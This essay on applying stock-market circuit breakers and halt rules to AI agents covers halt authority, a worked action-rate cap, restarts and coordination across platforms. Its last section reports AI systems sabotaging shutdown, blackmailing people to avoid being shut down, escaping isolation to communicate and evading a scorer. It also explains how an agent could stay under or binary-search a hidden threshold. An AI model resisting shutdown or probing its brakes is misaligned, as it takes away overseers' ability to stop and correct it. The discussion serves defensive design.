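AI is furthest behind markets in establishing who has the authority to order a halt. American traders know who will halt the market and at what level, because the SEC approved the rule years ago. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully set out how to coordinate a stop or when the system could start again.

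Traders can plan for a halt at a 7 percent fall in the market, but the US government's order of 12 June 2026 had no preset trigger for Anthropic's customers to watch. The order barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a known way around the models' safeguards, but it didn't publish the order or state its legal basis.

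Perez also used two language models to classify about 1,200 incidents of harm from AI, and found that in roughly 80 percent of them nobody stopped the system. Collections of incidents tend to leave out cases where someone stepped in before harm occurred, so the figure probably understates how often people stop AI systems. The classification is more useful for showing why nobody intervened. People mostly lacked the technical means to stop agents, and mostly lacked the legal authority or an institution to act on economic and social harms.

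Giving everyone the authority to stop a system doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Perez describes a man who was caught in an escalator at a Massachusetts station for more than 20 minutes while passengers walked past without pressing the stop button beside them. This favours automatic triggers, provided they respond to the right things.

### A hypothetical cap on actions per minute

Suppose an airline's AI agents normally take 10,000 actions a minute, each a message to a passenger or a change to a booking. The airline limits them with a rule modeled on a price band. The reference level is the average number of actions per minute over the previous five minutes. If the count for one minute is more than 50 percent above that level, software holds the agents to the reference level for the next five minutes. The table applies this rule to four invented cases.

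| Event | Actions per minute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of agents start answering each other's messages in a loop | Double within a minute | Cap triggers |
| A storm cancels flights and passengers ask for new ones | Double within a minute | Cap triggers |
| Agents keep creating more agents | Grow by 5 percent a minute | Cap never triggers |
| One agent deletes the bookings database | Rise by one | Cap never triggers |

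The storm causes a false halt, and the rule then keeps it going. Passengers need 20,000 actions a minute, but the agents may take only 10,000, so after five minutes 50,000 actions are waiting. The cap has kept the average for those five minutes at 10,000, so the limit is still 15,000, and the first minute of uncapped work triggers the cap again. Some funds also had repeated halts on 24 August 2015, when trading resumed with an old reference price.

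The airline could base the reference level on the actions requested instead of the actions taken. After five minutes of the storm, the average would be 20,000 a minute and the limit 30,000. The agents could then handle the 20,000 new actions arriving each minute plus 10,000 from the queue, which would clear it in another five minutes. But the loop generates requests too, and after five minutes it would also have raised its own limit, so somebody still has to find out what caused the surge before lifting the cap.

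Gradual growth does not trigger the cap because the average rises with it. If activity grows 5 percent a minute, each minute's count is only about 15 percent above the average of the previous five minutes, yet activity grows nearly nineteenfold in an hour. Any steady growth slower than about 15 percent a minute also stays under the cap.

A second, fixed ceiling of 30,000 actions a minute would catch the 5 percent growth after 23 minutes. It resembles the wider range that many European exchanges measure from the last auction price. Someone would have to raise the ceiling as the airline gained passengers. American exchanges neglected a similar task for more than eight years when they set their halts in Dow points. Catching the deleted database would require a rule about deletions, because no ceiling on total actions would detect it.

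A wider band reduces false halts, but it's hard to predict by how much. If the counts followed a bell curve and each minute were independent of the others, a threshold three standard deviations above the average would cause about two false halts a day, and a threshold at five would cause one every six or seven years. But a storm or a news report can double real demand within a minute, so the wider band would cause false halts far more often than that. The airline would learn the true rate only by running the rule for some time without letting it stop anything.

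### No single number to watch

A share index combines the decisions of millions of people into one public figure. AI has no obvious equivalent, as meelod concedes in *Useful Is Not Governable*, an essay that otherwise defends the comparison with finance. A biased hiring tool or a misleading medical summary may do harm that is slow and hard to price. Even a simple limit is hard to define for an AI agent. A position limit has a clear meaning for a trading program, but an agent's limit could apply to spending, messages to outsiders or access to private files. An agent can also stay within every limit while pursuing the wrong goal.

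meelod answers that finance supplies a set of questions and not a template. They include what a system is able to do, which limits it can't exceed and who is responsible for them. That is sensible advice, but it gives up on much of the analogy.

Exchanges don't depend on one number. The S&P 500 barely moved during Knight Capital's accident, but a simple check on the firm's own orders would have caught it. A company can build similar checks for an agent with a defined job, such as limits on how much a purchasing agent spends and how many files a coding agent deletes.

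These checks work inside one company, but they don't form a circuit breaker for all AI agents, because measures such as deleted files and dollars spent can't be added into a meaningful index. Using many separate signals also causes more false halts. If each of ten signals causes one a month, the operator has ten a month to investigate.

### Too many places to act

US shares trade on exchanges and other venues that must all observe the same halt. But AI agents can run on any company's servers or on a home computer, and act through many websites. A cascade among them could spread across many platforms, and no single operator could stop it. Reid and colleagues found that operators have no forum for agreeing on a joint halt, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if a halt caused disruption.

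Owners can also easily dilute a limit on individual agents by running more of them. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or about 88 agents per owner. A cap therefore needs a reliable way to link agents to the people responsible for them, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted body that issues identities for this purpose.

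One way around this is to put the brake where the model runs. A company that runs a model for thousands of customers can slow all of their agents at once, wherever they act. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a danger this would suit, in which copies of one agent make the same mistake in many firms at once. The paper also raises the possibility of restricting agents to approved platforms, while Perez proposes giving officials emergency power to order a stop at the infrastructure level. These measures would be hard to apply to people who download a model and run it on their own machines.

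The attack on Hugging Face suggests that brakes could also be placed on the systems AI agents target. The company stopped the intruding agents without knowing where they came from, because it controlled the system they were attacking. A bank or hospital could likewise limit how fast any outsider, human or machine, can act on its systems. It wouldn't have to identify AI agents first, but the limit would protect only that bank or hospital.

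Brakes that span several platforms still matter for cascades, and Reid and colleagues argue for building them soon. They expect such brakes to be cheaper to build while agents are only starting to interact in open environments, and perhaps impossible to add once large numbers of agents operate there. The exchanges' experience only partly supports this argument. Regulators added price bands to a fully automated stock market after 2010, but they already had authority over every exchange.

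### Actions that nobody can cancel

The exchanges could cancel the worst trades of the Flash Crash because they had a record of every trade, and the shares and money had not yet changed hands. Many of an agent's actions can't be reversed this way. Once a company's agent has sent a confidential file to another company, the sender can't control what the recipient's agents do with it. Pausing the sender's agent at that point protects only the files it hasn't sent.

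Stopping an AI agent in the middle of a task can itself cause damage. If an agent has deleted a company's old customer records but hasn't finished copying in the new ones, a pause leaves the company without a complete set. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk systems in a safe state, but Perez notes that such rules seldom specify what counts as safe.

Designers can make more actions reversible. Reid and colleagues suggest clearance periods, which are delays between when two agents agree on a transaction and when it takes effect. Suppose a company's purchasing agent places ten orders a minute, and each becomes final after an hour. If someone pauses the agent after several hours, the company can still cancel the last 600 orders.

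Tomašev and colleagues would also require agents to deposit money before taking on high-stakes tasks, to compensate anyone the agents harmed. Deposits pay for damage but don't undo it. Clearance periods do undo it, but they suit purchases much better than conversations, since few customers would wait an hour for each reply. For actions that are both urgent and irreversible, the operator needs a check beforehand, like Citigroup's hard blocks on very large orders, rather than a brake that responds afterwards.

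### Restarting without an auction

An auction lets a stock resume trading at a price set by the waiting orders, without anyone judging whether the market is healthy. The tasks waiting for AI agents have no common price. An operator could auction the first places in the queue, but the bids would show which tasks were most urgent to their owners, not which were safe to resume.

Restarting AI systems therefore depends more on judgment. Perez sees the return of Anthropic's models as the kind of structured reopening that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July 2026, after the company trained a filter to block the method shown to bypass its safeguards.

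Requiring evidence of a repair is better than using a timer. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash ended while the large seller's program was still running, and a timed pause would also have let Knight's router resume its unwanted trades. But the Anthropic models took 19 days to become fully available again, and that delay would be intolerable after a false halt. Tomašev and colleagues want a separate procedure for resuming safely when the analysis finds that a stop was unnecessary.

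For most agents, an operator could combine evidence with a gradual restart. It would first discard outdated tasks, such as a request to rebook a flight that had already left. It could then let a small share of the agents run and raise that share in steps as long as the original fault didn't return. American exchanges similarly extend a pause until an auction succeeds, but the operator would have to decide what counts as success.

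### Systems that might work around the brake

Traders evade brakes to make money, but few of them would gain if the market collapsed. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, might have no such reason for restraint. It could keep its activity just below the threshold or do its damage before the brake took effect. Agents might even set off instability deliberately, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). If a general pause also stopped the agents that defend a company's network, a false alarm could make an attack easier.

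There is already some evidence that AI systems can interfere with the controls on them. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 had set up a message board even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They had also tried to evade the program that scored their work.

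This doesn't prove that a system would plan around a circuit breaker. The July agents were running with reduced safeguards in a test of their hacking ability, and outside investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring worked. But a designer can no longer safely assume that agents will leave a circuit breaker alone. The agents shouldn't have permission to change its settings, and the software that measures their activity shouldn't depend on their reports.

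Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they recommend secret triggers that change over time. Reid and colleagues also want to keep some triggers hidden. Secrecy alone is weak protection if an agent can experiment. If the threshold lies between 10,000 and 20,000 actions a minute, an agent that tries the middle of the remaining range each time could locate it to within 80 actions in seven attempts. But on average about half of those attempts would trigger the brake, and a series of unexplained halts should alert the operator. Changing the threshold every day would make earlier attempts much less useful.

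Secrecy also hurts honest users, who can't plan around a limit they don't know. Outsiders can't check whether the limit is strict enough either, which is already a problem with European exchanges' unpublished caps on orders. A regulator could inspect the thresholds in confidence, but that would give more power to whoever controls the brake. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture a central brake and disable it or use it as a weapon.

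A fixed ceiling on actions per minute can slow an AI system even if the system has detected the exact limit. If stealing a company's customer files takes 600,000 actions, a ceiling of 10,000 a minute leaves at least an hour in which someone might notice. The airline's moving band offers much less protection, because a system could raise its own limit by speeding up gradually. Neither limit would help against harm that takes only one action, such as sending a password to an accomplice.
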